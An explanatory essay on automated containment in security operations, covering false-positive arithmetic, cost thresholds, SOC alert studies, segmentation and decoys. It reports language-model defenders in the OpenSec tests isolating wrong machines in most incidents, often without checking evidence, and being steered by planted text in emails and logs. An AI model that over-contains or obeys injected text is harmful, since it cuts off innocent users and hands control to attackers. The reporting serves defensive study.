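*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the problem with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. People who guess a much higher number are overlooking how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

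The same arithmetic applies to a company with 10,000 machines. A month contains 300,000 machine-days, and in this example one of them involves an intrusion. A detector catches 99% of intrusions and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean machine-days. If software isolates every flagged machine, the expected numbers for the month are

right isolations = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

wrong isolations = 299,999 × 0.001 ≈ 300.

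The company isolates about ten uncompromised machines a day, or about 300 for each real intrusion. Precision, the share of isolations that hit a real intrusion, is about 0.33%.

Improving precision would require a lower false-positive rate, because even a detector that missed no intrusions would be barely more precise. For half the isolations to be right, the rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300,000. Reaching the 99% precision that Microsoft requires of its attack disruption would take a rate of about 1 in 30 million, or one wrong isolation every eight years at this company.

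Axelsson reached a similar result for a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the detector recognised all 20 affected records, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. He didn't expect this to improve, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

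But the base rate isn't the same everywhere. Once defenders know that an intruder controls one machine, the machines it has recently contacted are much more likely to be compromised too. If one in 100 of them is, the same detector has a precision of

(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

A detector that is useless for searching a whole company's network can therefore be good enough to track an intruder who has already been found. This favours systems like Microsoft's, which link related events before acting.

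Combining weak signals can also raise precision. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) did this at a company with more than 50,000 employees and found all 592 attacks with two false positives. Their system examined alerts that other software had already raised, so attacks made up a larger share of its input than they would for a detector watching every machine. It was also designed to direct analysts' attention. Automated containment would need the same precision at the moment it acts, when some of the signals may not have arrived yet.

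### When is it worth acting at once?

Low precision doesn't rule out automated containment if mistakes are cheap. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a wrong action, and *L* the loss avoided by acting now instead of after human review. Acting at once saves *pL* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the saving is larger, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

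If *L* is $1 million and isolating a laptop by mistake costs $2,000 in lost work and support, the threshold is 0.2%. It rises to 33% for a server that costs $500,000 to isolate by mistake.

The detector with 0.33% precision passes the test for laptops. If all 10,000 machines were laptops, its mistakes would cost about $600,000 a month and its correct isolations would save $990,000 on average. But if *L* were $500,000, the company would lose money. Either way, the detector would cut off ten employees a day.

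Faster intruders lower the threshold because they do more of their damage during the review. Using the exponential model of breakout times, with mean *m*, a review that takes time *r*, and an extra loss *V* if the intruder breaks out,

*L* = *V* × (1 − e^(−*r*/*m*)).

The table assumes a 30-minute review, a loss of $2 million from a breakout, and software that contains every real intrusion instantly.

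| Mean breakout time | *L* | Threshold for the laptop | Threshold for the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 h (CrowdStrike's 2019 average) | $108,000 | 1.8% | 82% |
| 48 min (2024) | $929,000 | 0.21% | 35% |
| 29 min (2025) | $1.29 million | 0.15% | 28% |
| 6 min (hypothetical) | $1.99 million | 0.10% | 20% |

The company should have waited for a person when facing the intruders of 2019, unless it was fairly sure that someone had compromised the server. It should act against the faster intruders of 2025 even if the alert is more likely to be false than true. Even faster intruders would make little further difference, because *L* can't exceed *V* and so the server's threshold never falls below 20%.

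Slow review lowers the threshold, just as a fast intruder does. If nobody reads alerts for nine hours overnight, the server's threshold for an intruder with a mean breakout time of nine hours is 28%, the same as for a 29-minute intruder during the day. A company without night staff therefore has reason to let its software act on weaker evidence at night. But *C* is also higher at night because nobody is there to undo a mistake.

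*C* is hardest to estimate in dollars where people could be hurt. Cutting off a hospital server that holds drug records may delay treatment. But an intruder who encrypts that server will also delay treatment, probably for much longer, so *L* is high as well. With *C* at $500,000 and *L* at $10 million, the threshold is under 5%. A machine's importance therefore doesn't by itself justify leaving it out of automated containment, though it is a reason to estimate both costs carefully.

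*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies", which fall between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting allows more evidence to arrive, which can change *p*, but it also gives the intruder more time. A five-minute wait would take up about a sixth of the average breakout time in 2025, and most of a six-minute breakout.

### False alarms in a working SOC

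Organisations rarely publish their alert records. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois with a nine-person SOC, is an exception. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues classified 14.4 million of the centre's network alerts by cause, using data from December 2020 to July 2022.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
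|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Attacks that failed | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Only 1,114 alerts, about one in 13,000, came from successful attacks, and a single attack produced 1,101 of them. A SOC that isolated a machine after each alert would have had three real intrusions to stop in 20 months. Isolating the target of a failed attack would also be a mistake, because the attacker would have taken a machine offline without breaking into it.

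The largest group is benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly report an event with a legitimate explanation. At this centre, many came from outside firms it had hired to test its security. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 SOC staff for *99% False Positives*. The staff attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers, which they distinguished from alarms with no real event behind them. The distinction matters for automation because a more exact rule won't remove a benign trigger. The software needs information about the circumstances, such as whether a scan was scheduled or an administrator had permission.

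The centre had already automated some of its response. A router blocked internet addresses that matched patterns in which the SOC had high confidence, handling 44.9% of the alerts. Yang and colleagues found that benign triggers accounted for 17.5 percentage points of that, so about 39% of the alerts the router handled came from legitimate activity, a poor result for a system designed to be conservative. The share of blocked addresses that were innocent may differ, since one busy scanner can raise thousands of alerts. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the router. Wrongly blocking a scanner does little harm, which may be why the SOC could tolerate such errors.

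Caution about isolating machines can give an intruder more time, as one attack at the centre shows. At 3.42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines. By the time an analyst cut it off at 7.11 a.m., the server had raised 1,100 alerts, while the average machine there raised 0.14 in four hours. Software that isolated machines with extremely unusual alert counts could probably have acted much sooner and still met any of the thresholds above.

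Such clear evidence isn't always available. Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no network alerts. Broader rules could help catch such attacks, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at a SOC, found that rules cause significantly more needless work if they match a general characteristic of attacks or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. If software isolates machines based on such rules, it will cause needless outages.

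Many analysts don't trust software to act alone. In a survey of only 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 18 agreed that detection needs a human in the loop. Such distrust can leave malware in place. In 2013, the retailer Target's new detection software recognised intruders' malware and could have deleted it automatically, but security staff had turned that function off. When the alert reached the company's security operations centre in Minneapolis, nobody acted on it.

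### What product tests can show

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tests security products against imitations of real intruders. CyberScoop quoted William Booth, who manages the tests, as saying of the 2024 round, "Some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates". In 2025 MITRE put "greater emphasis on protection", meaning a product's ability to block and contain an attack in progress, and in such a test blocking something legitimate matters more than raising a false alert.

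MITRE's 2025 evaluation included a test in which all the activity was harmless. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, products from three of the 11 participating companies (Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos) blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test, on the trust settings between account systems, because it was too hard to tell legitimate administration from an attack. Automated containment has to make that difficult distinction at every company that uses it.

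Cybereason nevertheless advertised "100% accuracy with zero false positives" in the same round. Both statements could be true if Cybereason counted only the detection tests and Forrester described the blocking test, but a customer deciding whether to let the software act needs the blocking result. CrowdStrike (2025) also claimed zero false positives, and Forrester's list gives no reason to doubt it. Microsoft didn't take part, so the round did not test its 99% precision.

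Even a perfect score is weak evidence that errors are rare. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* clean machine-days is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. Testing 100 clean machines for five days gives 500 machine-days, and a product with a false-positive rate of 0.5% could still get through that test without an error. At that rate, the company with 10,000 machines would wrongly isolate machines 1,500 times a month. Ruling out rates above 1 in 300,000 takes about 900,000 clean machine-days without an error, more than a laboratory is likely to provide. That company could collect them in three months by running the software without letting it act.

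For its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test* (2025), the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives ran 50 attacks against each of 12 products and rated the cost of their over-blocking and needless reports. Seven products had no such cost, and the cost was low for two, moderate for two and high for one. These errors made a large difference to the estimated total cost. ESET's product scored slightly higher than CrowdStrike's on prevention and response, 98.0% against 97.7%, and its list price was a third of CrowdStrike's. But AV-Comparatives estimated its five-year cost at $2,132 per computer, against $1,245 for CrowdStrike's, which had no over-blocking costs.

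The laboratory assumes that a product that fails its accuracy test costs a company $1.76 million a year, compared with $4.4 million for a breach. Using such a product for five years would cost as much as two breaches. The $1.76 million is an old estimate of what companies waste on inaccurate security information, adjusted for inflation. It is a rough guide to time lost on false alerts and could be far too low for a hospital that loses a server.

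### What "98% accuracy" leaves out

CrowdStrike says its AI system Charlotte triages alerts with "over 98% accuracy". A footnote in the company's *Stopping Cloud Breaches at Machine Speed* defines accuracy as how often Charlotte's decisions match those of CrowdStrike's own analysts. The figure doesn't show how many of the disagreements are false alarms and how many are missed attacks.

A 98% agreement rate could describe very different systems. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and analysts judge every alert correctly. A system that dismissed all 1,000 would agree with the analysts 98% of the time but stop no intruders. A system that recognised all 20 attacks but mistook 20 harmless alerts for attacks would also score 98%. Half of the containment actions based on its verdicts would be wrong, though it might still be excellent for laptops.

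Analysts also make mistakes, which a system trained on their decisions may learn. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to 12 SOC employees from the organisation that had received them, and the employees judged 83% correctly. The cost threshold, however, is calculated as if human review were perfect. If a reviewer sometimes dismisses a real alert, waiting for the review saves less than the formula implies, so the threshold for acting at once should be lower.

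### AI models that contain too much

A model can recognise an attack correctly and still cut off uncompromised machines along with the compromised one. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models on 40 simulated incidents each. In every incident, the attacker went from a phishing email to stolen passwords, lateral movement and theft. The defending model had 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, and could isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts.

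| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong action | Share of the incidents it acted in that had a wrong action | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Barnes considers Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it investigated for longer and made wrong containments in fewer incidents. The fourth column, calculated from his figures, weakens that conclusion. When Sonnet acted, it hit a wrong target about as often as DeepSeek did. It seemed restrained mostly because it did not act in 37.5% of the incidents, although each had a real attacker.

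All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, and they took roughly four wrong actions for every ten right ones. About 70% of their actions were therefore right, well above the 33% threshold for a $500,000 server. But every test in the experiment involved a real attack. Barnes didn't test what the models do when nothing is wrong, which is the case for most alerts in a real SOC. The models also took between 46% and 62% of their containment actions without first looking up trustworthy evidence about the target.

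The four models were current in January 2026, and newer ones may do better. *SecRespond* (2026), published six months later, tested 23 models on copies of hacked cloud machines. The models reliably found problems that alerts had flagged, but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. None fully detected and repaired the damage in any of the ten cases. An agent that cuts off an uncompromised machine can therefore also leave the intruder a way back in.

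### When the mistakes come all at once

The base-rate calculation spreads 300 wrong isolations over a month, but one fault can cause many mistakes at once. Cutting off 300 machines in the same minute is far worse than cutting off ten a day.

According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, administrators at various organisations reported mass lockouts from Entra ID, Microsoft's service for company accounts, over the Easter weekend of 2025. Microsoft's software had flagged the accounts' passwords as leaked, although they were not in use anywhere else. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* attributes the lockouts to a new feature that looks for customers' passwords in stolen data and revokes those it finds.

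Microsoft gave a different cause. According to Cyber Security News, the company said it had mistakenly recorded some users' sign-in tokens in its own logs and then invalidated them as a precaution, which set off false warnings between 4 and 9 a.m. UTC on Sunday 20 April. But Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes a lockout on the Saturday morning, soon after the new feature had appeared in the author's organisation. Either the reported hours are incomplete or the feature locked out some users by itself. If Microsoft's account is right, one protective action triggered false attack warnings in another part of the same service, and a more cautious first step might have prevented both the warnings and the lockouts.

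The customers had done nothing to cause these lockouts, and testing the software on their own networks beforehand wouldn't have revealed the fault. A supplier's error can spread much further. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. The outage shows that when the same program has deep control over machines at thousands of organisations, a single automated error can reach them all before anyone can intervene. It isn't evidence of how often containment errs, because no software had mistaken those computers for compromised ones.

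### Intruders who provoke containment

So far the errors have been accidents. But an intruder who knows that software will isolate any machine that looks compromised can try to make a healthy one look that way. If this works, the defence causes the outage. Axelsson predicted in 2000 that intruders would increasingly attack detection systems.

Barnes tested one version of this on the four language models. The simulated emails and logs contained text written to influence the defending model, which had to read them to do its job. Crude commands to ignore its instructions worked in 0 to 7% of cases, while text that imitated the ordinary language of security work succeeded in 15 to 25%. Barnes counted any action in which the model used a name or address found only in the planted text. Some of those actions may have been harmless searches, so the text probably provoked containment less often than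 these figures suggest.

A fixed playbook isn't open to persuasion, but its behaviour is predictable, so an intruder may learn what triggers it. Either system should give the most weight to evidence an outsider can't easily fake, such as a log kept by the machine's own monitoring software, and less to the text of an email the intruder wrote.

An intruder can also provoke pointless isolations in the hope that the company will turn the software off, as Target did with its automatic deletion. Axelsson cites similar advice from 1948, that burglars should test an alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

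### Making mistakes cheaper and rarer

Reversing a mistake quickly lowers *C*, so weaker evidence is enough to justify acting. If an isolated server costs a company $100,000 an hour and takes five hours to restore, *C* is $500,000. If isolation ends after 15 minutes unless a person extends it, *C* falls to $25,000. With *L* at $1 million, the threshold drops from 33% to 2.4%. The lower threshold holds only if the server's services recover as soon as the connection returns, which a company should test beforehand, and if a person reviews the case within the 15 minutes. At night there may be nobody to extend the isolation, and a real intruder could get back in when it ends.

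Excluding a machine from automated containment amounts to setting its threshold at 100%, which removes both the risk of a wrong isolation and the protection. For a server with a high *L*, it may be better to require stronger evidence or use a milder action, such as blocking one suspicious connection. Full exclusion makes most sense for the accounts that staff need to undo containment. In the student's test of Microsoft's software, an exempt emergency account would have let an administrator back in, though such an account needs close monitoring.

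A limit on actions per hour protects against mass errors. If the company's 300 monthly mistakes fell at random across 200 working hours, they would average 1.5 an hour, and more than ten in an hour would happen less than once a century. Reaching a limit of ten is therefore strong evidence of a single fault causing many errors, alarms triggered on purpose, or a very large attack, all of which need a person's immediate attention.

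The limit does the most harm in a large attack. When ransomware is spreading to thousands of devices, software that stops after ten isolations leaves the rest exposed. An intruder could also deliberately trigger alarms to use up the limit before the real attack. Instead of stopping at the limit, the software could switch to a less disruptive action that affects many machines, such as pausing file transfers between them. Suppliers also need their own limits. In the Entra case, one administrator reported about half a dozen blocked accounts, according to TechRadar. That number would look unremarkable at a single organisation, and only Microsoft could have seen that users were being locked out at many customers at once.

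Decoys reduce the number of mistakes. A fake administrator account or a file of invented passwords has no legitimate use, so almost anyone who touches it is suspect. If the company has 12 intrusions a year, 30% of the intruders touch a decoy, and employees touch one by accident once a year, there will be 3.6 real alarms for each false one, a precision of 78%. That is enough to justify isolating even the $500,000 server at once. The decoys miss 70% of the intruders, so the company still needs its other detectors.

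The accident rate will be higher if the company's own software touches the decoys. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had raised scanning alerts and that nobody could immediately explain. Some belonged to legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without telling the SOC. A company with such scanners would have to find and list them first, or it would isolate its own security tools when they touched the decoys.

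## Can defenders slow the intruder instead?

Defenders can slow an intruder by leaving fewer network connections to use and fewer passwords to steal. In one test, dividing a network made an attack take 3 to 9.5 times as long. A fast AI agent can recover much of that time if the delay comes only from having to search more, but speed doesn't help it find a password that isn't there.

In the exponential model, tripling the mean breakout time from 29 to 87 minutes would let a team that still takes 60 minutes to respond contain 50% of intruders before breakout, instead of 13%. Hutchins prefers this kind of prevention to defences that react with AI.

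### Dividing the network

In a flat network, any machine can connect to any other. Segmentation allows only some connections, so an intruder has to find a machine with a permitted route to the target, and may have to pass through several. Segmentation limited the damage at DIVD, but a single incident can't show how much it delays an intruder.

*Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* (2020), by the security-testing firm Bishop Fox, measured that time. Illumio, which sells segmentation software, paid for the work. The testers started on one machine and had to find a database of fake personal records among about 100 servers, without knowing which connections the network allowed.

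| Network | Permitted connections | Time to the database | Connections blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | All | 30 min | 0 |
| Divided by environment | Production machines with each other, development machines with each other | 1 h 30 min | 16,902 |
| Divided by application | Machines running the same application in the same environment | 2 h 15 min | 64,033 |
| Divided by tier | Mostly those each part of an application needs | 4 h 45 min | 181,772 |

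Bishop Fox's *Quantifying the Impact of Micro-Segmentation* describes these as increases of 300 to 950%, but the new times are 3 to 9.5 times as long as the original, which is an increase of 200 to 850%.

A team that takes 60 minutes to respond could never have saved the database on the flat network. With the loosest segmentation, it could have saved the database if it detected the intruder within the first 30 minutes, and with the strictest, within the first 3 hours 45 minutes. The blocked connections could also have served as warnings.

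The size of the effect is uncertain because the testers attacked each segmented network of this size only once. They attacked the flat network twice, taking four hours the first time and 30 minutes once they knew what to look for. Some of the extra time on the segmented networks may therefore have been spent learning unfamiliar rules, so a second attempt might have been faster. On the other hand, every machine in the test accepted the same login. Real intruders usually need more passwords, so segmentation could delay them longer.

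The test also measured the time to reach the database, not breakout time. In all three segmented networks, the testers could still reach nine other machines from the first one. To lengthen breakout time, a company has to restrict connections from the machines where intruders usually start, such as employees' laptops.

### A second proof of identity for administrators

An administrator's password often works on many machines. If every administrative connection also requires a second proof of identity, such as approving a prompt on a phone or touching a hardware key, an intruder who has only the password can't connect.

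No published experiment seems to isolate how much this slows lateral movement. The closest evidence comes from Balassone and colleagues' runs, in which AI attackers often took over the defender's own management tool, helped by unchanged default passwords. Requiring a second proof of identity might have made those passwords useless on their own.

Phone approval prompts give less protection if the intruder can keep sending them. Suppose an administrator mistakenly approves 2% of unexpected prompts. An intruder that sends 50 has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ chance of getting in, or 64%. If the system locks after three refusals, the chance falls to 6%. A hardware key that the administrator touches only when signing in removes most of this risk.

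An intruder may still copy the token from a session that the administrator has already opened. Programs that sign in unattended can't approve a prompt, so companies tend to exempt the programs' accounts, which makes those accounts more attractive to steal.

### Credentials that open little and expire soon

A narrow credential gives access only to what its owner needs. In Sysdig's May 2026 case, cloud credentials from a programming notebook let the intruder fetch a key to another server. If the notebook didn't need that key, narrower credentials would have stopped the intruder from fetching it.

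Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested the effect of removing a leaked credential. A small language model attacked a simulated records service that leaked a working key on one of its pages. The model exported the records in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the 20 after Ghifiardi removed it. The model had at most eight requests and 90 seconds per session, and the service had no other planted weakness, so a stronger attacker on a real system might find another way in.

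Short-lived credentials work differently, because they stop an intruder who waits too long to use them. The intruder in the May case first used the stolen credentials at least 48 minutes after taking them. If a credential lasts an hour and is stolen at a random point in its life, there is an 80% chance that it will expire before an intruder who waits 48 minutes can use it. That chance falls to only 0.3% if an agent uses the credential within ten seconds, as the visitor to Amazon's honeypot did. A fast agent can also request a new credential if it still controls the machine that receives them.

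Expiry protects better against forgotten credentials. If the key that Barracuda gave its AI supplier had expired when the project ended, the attacker couldn't have used it, however fast the attack was.

### Decoys against people

Decoys add false routes, which can waste an intruder's time and raise an alarm. For *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues recruited more than 130 professional red teamers, people whom companies pay to attack their networks. Each worked alone for a day on a copy of the same network of 50 real machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but which nobody could break into.

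*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 participants. Those without decoys reported an average of 6.5 successful exploits, compared with 1.4 for those with decoys. The 1.4 figure should probably be nearer 2, because the two groups with decoys averaged 2.3 and 1.9. Of the commands in those groups that contained a machine's address, 52% contained the address of a decoy. Thirteen participants without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

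The researchers told some of the red teamers that there might be deception on the network. Among those facing decoys, the red teamers who were warned set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't. The warned red teamers seem to have gone looking for the deception. Both averages are shorter than a 29-minute breakout, but the red teamers had all day, and there were no defenders to act on the alerts.

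*The Moonraker Study* (2020) also found that deception kept people from completing a data theft, in this case with deception on the machines themselves.

### Decoys against AI agents

Fixed decoys distract AI agents much less. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had four language models each attack 15 vulnerable web applications, for 60 pairs of attacker and target. They counted a target as compromised if any of three attempts succeeded.

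| Defence | Targets compromised |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 |
| Fixed decoys and misleading text | 29 of 60 |
| Fixed imitation of a server | 19 of 60 |
| Imitation whose replies a language model writes | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

The agents ignored fixed decoys unrelated to their current plan, and gave up on others after one or two checks. AgentSnare creates new files and records as the agent explores, and keeps them consistent with what the agent has already seen.

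Half of the agents' actions went to AgentSnare's decoys. If that merely doubled the number of actions an attack needs, the 12.7-minute visit to Amazon's honeypot would take about 25 minutes. More usefully, the decoys convinced agents that they had finished. Of the 724 times an agent claimed success, 648 rested on evidence from the decoy. An operator who checks the results, as GTG-1002's did, could send the agent back. A real attacker also may not stop at the experiment's limit of 200 actions.

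*AgentTrap* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from decoys that adapt to the attacker. These decoys cut the success rate of eight AI attackers from 95.8% to 79.2%.

Fixed decoys can still work well as an alarm. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) builds a system that detects when a visitor touches a decoy or attacks a closely watched page, and sends that visitor to an isolated copy of the application from then on. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, the software used against DIVD, compromised 20 of the 40 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, the defence reduced the number ARTEX compromised from 15 to none.

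The system typically identified ARTEX within 20 to 27 seconds, after five or six requests. ARTEX then broke into the copy instead of the real application in 14 of the 40 cases and 12 of the 20. Without the defence, it succeeded in 20 and 15, but one run per application is too few to tell whether the defence also made the attacks harder. Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking the attacker, which might have protected the real applications just as well. Their system also treated all of an attacker's requests as coming from one visitor. If an intruder used six addresses, like the one in Sysdig's May case, the system might have to detect each address separately.

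Ghifiardi measured detection and prevention separately. When a real leaked key was available, an agent ignored the decoys beside it and exported the records in about a minute. When a fake key replaced the real one, the agent used it and lost access in 19 of 20 sessions. But removing the real key was enough to stop every export, so the fake key improved detection without preventing any more thefts.

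Agents may learn to avoid such traps. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent, Rouxii, that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the clues that give them away, and in 19% when they didn't. Rouxii still compromised none of the 15 applications that AgentSnare protected, but it had compromised only three of them without any defence.

In all these experiments, AI agents attacked single web applications. The results don't show how long decoys would delay an agent already inside a network and trying to reach other machines.

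### Does an agent's speed cancel the gain?

Speed helps an intruder most with searching. Bishop Fox repeated its test on 1,000 machines divided by application. Scanning from one machine after another would have taken 11 hours, but the testers ran scans in parallel and reached the database in 1 hour 51 minutes. That was less time than they had needed for 100 machines when they scanned in sequence.

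The fast agent in the usable-detection model works 24 times as fast as a person, so even a 9.5-fold delay would leave it faster than a person who wasn't delayed. If segmentation made its attack of 30 ten-second steps take 9.5 times as long, the attack would last 47.5 minutes instead of five. A team that needs 60 minutes to respond would still be too late, but one that needs four minutes would have time to respond to any detection in the first 43 minutes.

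Speed helps an agent guess passwords only if the system accepts guesses as fast as the agent makes them. At 80 a minute, the rate of Cairn's agents, trying 10,000 common passwords on one account takes about two hours. If the account accepts only five guesses every 15 minutes, the same list takes about three weeks, and a faster model wouldn't shorten that. An agent can still spread its guesses over many accounts, so the system also needs a limit on total guesses across all accounts.

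Even unlimited guessing fails if the password isn't on the attacker's list, as it did for Cairn's agents at one university. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts also helped keep the AI attacker out of the military network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe.

A closed network route is just as hard to get past quickly, unless the agent finds a flaw in the equipment that blocks it. Agents can find previously unknown flaws, and Cairn's agent found one in only 11 minutes, so a closed route also needs software updates and monitoring.

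### What the delay costs

Measures that slow intruders inconvenience many people slightly, whether or not there is an intruder, while automated containment disrupts a few people badly when it makes a mistake. If 50 administrators each make 20 connections a day and a second proof of identity takes 15 seconds, they lose about four hours a day between them. At $100 an hour over 21 working days, that is $8,750 a month. The wrong isolations in the earlier example of 10,000 laptops cost about $600,000, although that software acted on every alert. An administrator who has lost their phone during an emergency repair could be delayed by far more than 15 seconds.

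Segmentation takes more work to set up because someone has to find out which connections each program needs, including rare ones such as a payroll system's yearly connection to a tax server. Software can record connections for a month before it blocks any, but it would probably miss that one. Blocking it could be as disruptive as wrongly isolating a machine, though the company can correct the rule and test it again when it chooses.

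Old systems may be unable to run segmentation software or accept a second proof of identity. A company can put an old factory controller behind a gateway that checks who is connecting, but it then has another machine to maintain. An intruder who takes over the gateway can also reach the controller.

The rules also need upkeep. Akamai, which sells segmentation software, warns that they can become outdated or too permissive without anyone noticing. A survey commissioned by Akamai (2025) found that more than 90% of organisations used some segmentation, but only about 35% had the finer kind that controls connections between individual machines or programs.

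Decoys can be cheap. In Roh and colleagues' tests, planning them typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application. Mistakes are a bigger concern. If the software sends a customer to the copy, the customer may keep placing orders that never reach the company, and Roh and colleagues' system had no way to send such a visitor back. An automated browser never triggered a transfer in 117 runs, but it only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload files. Ghifiardi found another source of false alarms when a legitimate AI agent used a fake key even though it had the correct one. Companies that run such agents can't assume that anyone who touches a decoy is an intruder.

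Slowing intruders can also make containment less disruptive, because software can wait for better evidence before isolating a machine. In the earlier example, isolating a $500,000 server without a 30-minute review was worthwhile if the alert had at least a 28% chance of being real. Tripling the mean breakout time from 29 to 87 minutes raises that threshold to 46%.
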